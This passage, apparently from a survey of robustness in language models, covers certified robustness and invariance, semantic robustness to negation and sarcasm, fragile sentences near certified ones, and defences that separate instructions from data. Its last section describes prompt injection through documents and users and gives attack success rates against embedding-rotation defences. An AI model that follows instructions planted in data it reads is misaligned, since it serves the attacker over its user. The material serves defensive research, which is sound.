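A distance measure is aligned with the task if every input with the same correct label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. Counting changed words fails this condition, as the example shows. With a misaligned measure, no single distance limit rules out both errors. A guarantee that reaches the nearest input with a different correct label forces the model to get that input wrong, while a guarantee that stops short doesn't cover inputs further away that should keep the original label.

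Finding an aligned measure is as hard as solving the task. Given one labelled example of each class, an aligned measure would always place a new input closest to the example from that input's class, so it would be a perfect classifier.

Earlier researchers had certified a network that classifies handwritten digits at 87% accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that tried to turn one digit into another within this limit, and had people label the results. On 100 of these images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof behind the certification was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label for images that people now saw as different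 digits.

Ordinary networks made this error less often. On images where changes of up to 0.3 had altered people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people's new answers 33% of the time, while one trained to resist changes of that size never did. Accuracy on the standard test images doesn't reveal this difference because they include no such borderline cases. A text collection that contains "the dog bit the man" but never "the man bit the dog" could hide the same problem.

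Designers of text models can avoid part of this trade-off because they can list the allowed changes instead of measuring a distance. A synonym list can allow "hound" for "dog" without allowing "man" for "dog", so a model that resists every listed replacement can still tell "dog" from "man". The list only has to be right about the replacements it contains. Some designs ignore more changes than any such list requires. For example, a classifier that averages fixed word vectors ignores word order.

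Models that are equally stable can differ greatly in sensitivity. In Aspillaga and colleagues' inference tests, a misspelled word reduced the accuracy of BERT and a plain LSTM by about the same proportion, but BERT was right far more often on antonyms.

Training data can help too. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained their robust digit networks on shifted and rotated images, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. The researchers mention a similar idea for text, in which people make the smallest edits that change a document's meaning.

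### Negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm

Even a correct synonym list covers only a small part of how people reword things. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) note that a model may treat "the movie was good" and "the film was nice" alike and still misread "an enjoyable thriller". They call resistance to word replacements or small changes to word vectors "local robustness". They propose testing instead for semantic robustness, the ability to handle a linguistic phenomenon such as negation correctly.

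The test applies a rule to a text to produce new texts with known labels. For example, negating "the movie was good" gives "the movie was not good" and "it is false that the movie is good". Let p be the model's performance on the task, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect, and let p′ be its average performance on the new texts. The model is semantically robust to the rule if

p′ ≥ p − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. If p is 0.80 and τ is 0.05, p′ must be at least 0.75. A model gets no credit for merely keeping its answer, because the rule may change the correct one.

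La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks of four designs, each with about 40,000 parameters, on SST-2. They tested the networks on template sentences with negation, mixed sentiment ("a very boring plot for a very good movie") or sarcasm, then retrained them with extra examples of each phenomenon from another collection. The table gives averages over 20 models, and guessing would score 50%.

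| Accuracy (%), without → with extra examples | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40.3 → 40.6 | 47.1 → 49.1 | 51.4 → 53.0 |
| Convolutional | 40.3 → 42.5 | 49.9 → 52.7 | 46.8 → 46.8 |
| LSTM | 47.7 → 63.9 | 51.1 → 63.6 | 55.8 → 48.1 |
| Attention | 47.9 → 59.5 | 54.9 → 56.2 | 52.4 → 62.4 |

All four designs scored about 90% on the ordinary test, but without extra examples none did much better than guessing on the templates. The extra examples helped the LSTM and the attention network with negation but did almost nothing for the other two. Architecture affected whether a network could learn from examples of negation, but it did not provide an understanding of negation without them.

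Training on interval bounds did not consistently help. It raised the convolutional network's accuracy on negation from 37.5% to 49.5%, still no better than guessing, and lowered the fully connected network's accuracy on mixed sentiment from 47.1% to 29.2%. These results are weak evidence about models that resist synonym swaps, because the training covered changes of at most 0.01 in each coordinate of a word's vector, while the whole set of vectors was about 3.17 across. A region that small may not contain any other word.

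BERT scored 79.3% on the negation templates, 69.7% on mixed sentiment and about 84.5% on sarcasm. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that its pretraining matters much more than depth or attention. But on the more varied sentences of the other collection, BERT clearly beat the small fully connected network only on negation (85.5% against 63.0%). That network did better on mixed sentiment (69.8% against 60.2%), and both scored about 71% on sarcasm.

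### Fragile sentences near safe ones

A model can also pass a synonym test on one sentence and fail it on a very similar one. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in both ordinary networks and networks trained on their bounds. Their wider search could change up to six words of a test sentence, with DistilBERT proposing up to 20 natural replacements for each. They counted a new sentence as fragile if replacing one word with a listed synonym changed the model's answer.

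| Attack success rate (%), networks trained on their bounds | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic synonym attack | 28.0 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 56.0 |
| BAE | 63.1 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 71.6 |
| Fragile sentence within two changes | 81.5 | 91.0 | 62.9 | 91.2 |
| Fragile sentence within six changes | 88.4 | 96.0 | 77.5 | 96.2 |

The genetic attack fooled the convolutional network on only 23% of the test sentences, but 96% had a fragile sentence nearby. For both the convolutional network and the transformer, the search changed an average of only 1.3 words to find a fragile sentence. The synonyms came from the same list used to train the networks to resist attacks. A robustness certificate for a test sentence does not cover the sentences around it.

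The search succeeds if it finds a single fragile version of a sentence, so these figures don't mean that the models fail on 96% of similar sentences. With 20 options for each word, a ten-word sentence has up to 18,200 versions with one or two changes. Some of the synonym swaps were also unfair. In one case, the search changed "a bad high school production of grease" to "a bad high school production of musicals" and then replaced "bad" with "unhealthy". People judged that the swaps preserved the sentiment in 71% of the fragile sentences, compared with 85% of the original ones.

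Some fragility to synonym swaps is hard to avoid. If a series of small edits turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the model's answer has to change at some point. Near that point, even a slight difference between "film" and "movie" can change the answer. Synonym encoding avoids this, but only by discarding any real difference between the words it merges.

### Instructions and data

Sometimes the wording alone does not determine what a model should do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an email that says "Please translate the report into French". The assistant should mention this request in the summary. If the user types the same sentence directly, the assistant should translate the report. An ordinary network starts with the same embeddings in both cases and has to infer from context whether the sentence is an instruction or data, a weakness that prompt injection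 exploits.

Some designs mark the difference inside the network. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) assigns each token a level from 0 to 3 according to its source in the application. The network learns a vector for each level and adds it to the token's embedding.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead rotate the embeddings of all data tokens. They take the numbers in an embedding two at a time and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

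(a, b) → (−b, a).

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector has the same length and is at right angles to the old one, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none designed to resist attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions that mark instructions and data with special tokens and an explanatory prompt. They inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction or the data part of 9,160 inputs. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. Rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the standard versions, with little loss of usefulness for most of the models.

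They also ran standard prompt injection tests. In some, a document contains the unwanted instruction, and in others, a user tries to make the model break its system instructions. The table averages the results for the six models.

| Test | Source of the attack | Standard | Level vectors | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | document | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | document | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
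| StruQ-ID | document | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ-OOD | document | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
| TensorTrust | user | 45.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | user | 56.1% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| Purple | user | 73.1% | 75.4% | 70.3% |
| RuLES | user | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

Rotation lowered the average attack success rate on every test except RuLES, but many attacks still worked. The gain on StruQ-OOD came almost entirely from two models. The success rate fell to 7.6% for Qwen 3 and 10.8% for Mistral, but averaged 49% for the other four models, compared with 50% for the standard design. The standard Qwen 3's results varied widely between its three training runs, so the gain for Qwen 3 is uncertain. Attacks designed to defeat rotation might succeed more often than the ones in these benchmarks.

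There is good evidence that rotation itself causes the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave an inserted instruction unrotated embeddings, the model followed it almost twice as often. Level vectors gave no consistent benefit in these tests, perhaps because their effect fades inside the network. In Llama 3.1, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instructions from data at the input with either rotation or level vectors. In later layers, it did about as well with level vectors as with the standard design, and better with rotation.

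Because the surrounding software assigns the roles, an attacker can't turn a document into instructions by imitating the markers that separate instructions from data. But someone still has to decide which sources count as data. Treating all emails as data works when a user wants a summary, but not when the user says "follow the steps in this email". Zverev and colleagues restrict their method to systems where each token's role is known in advance, and they tested only single exchanges. They suggest combining it with software outside the model that controls how instructions and data move through the system.
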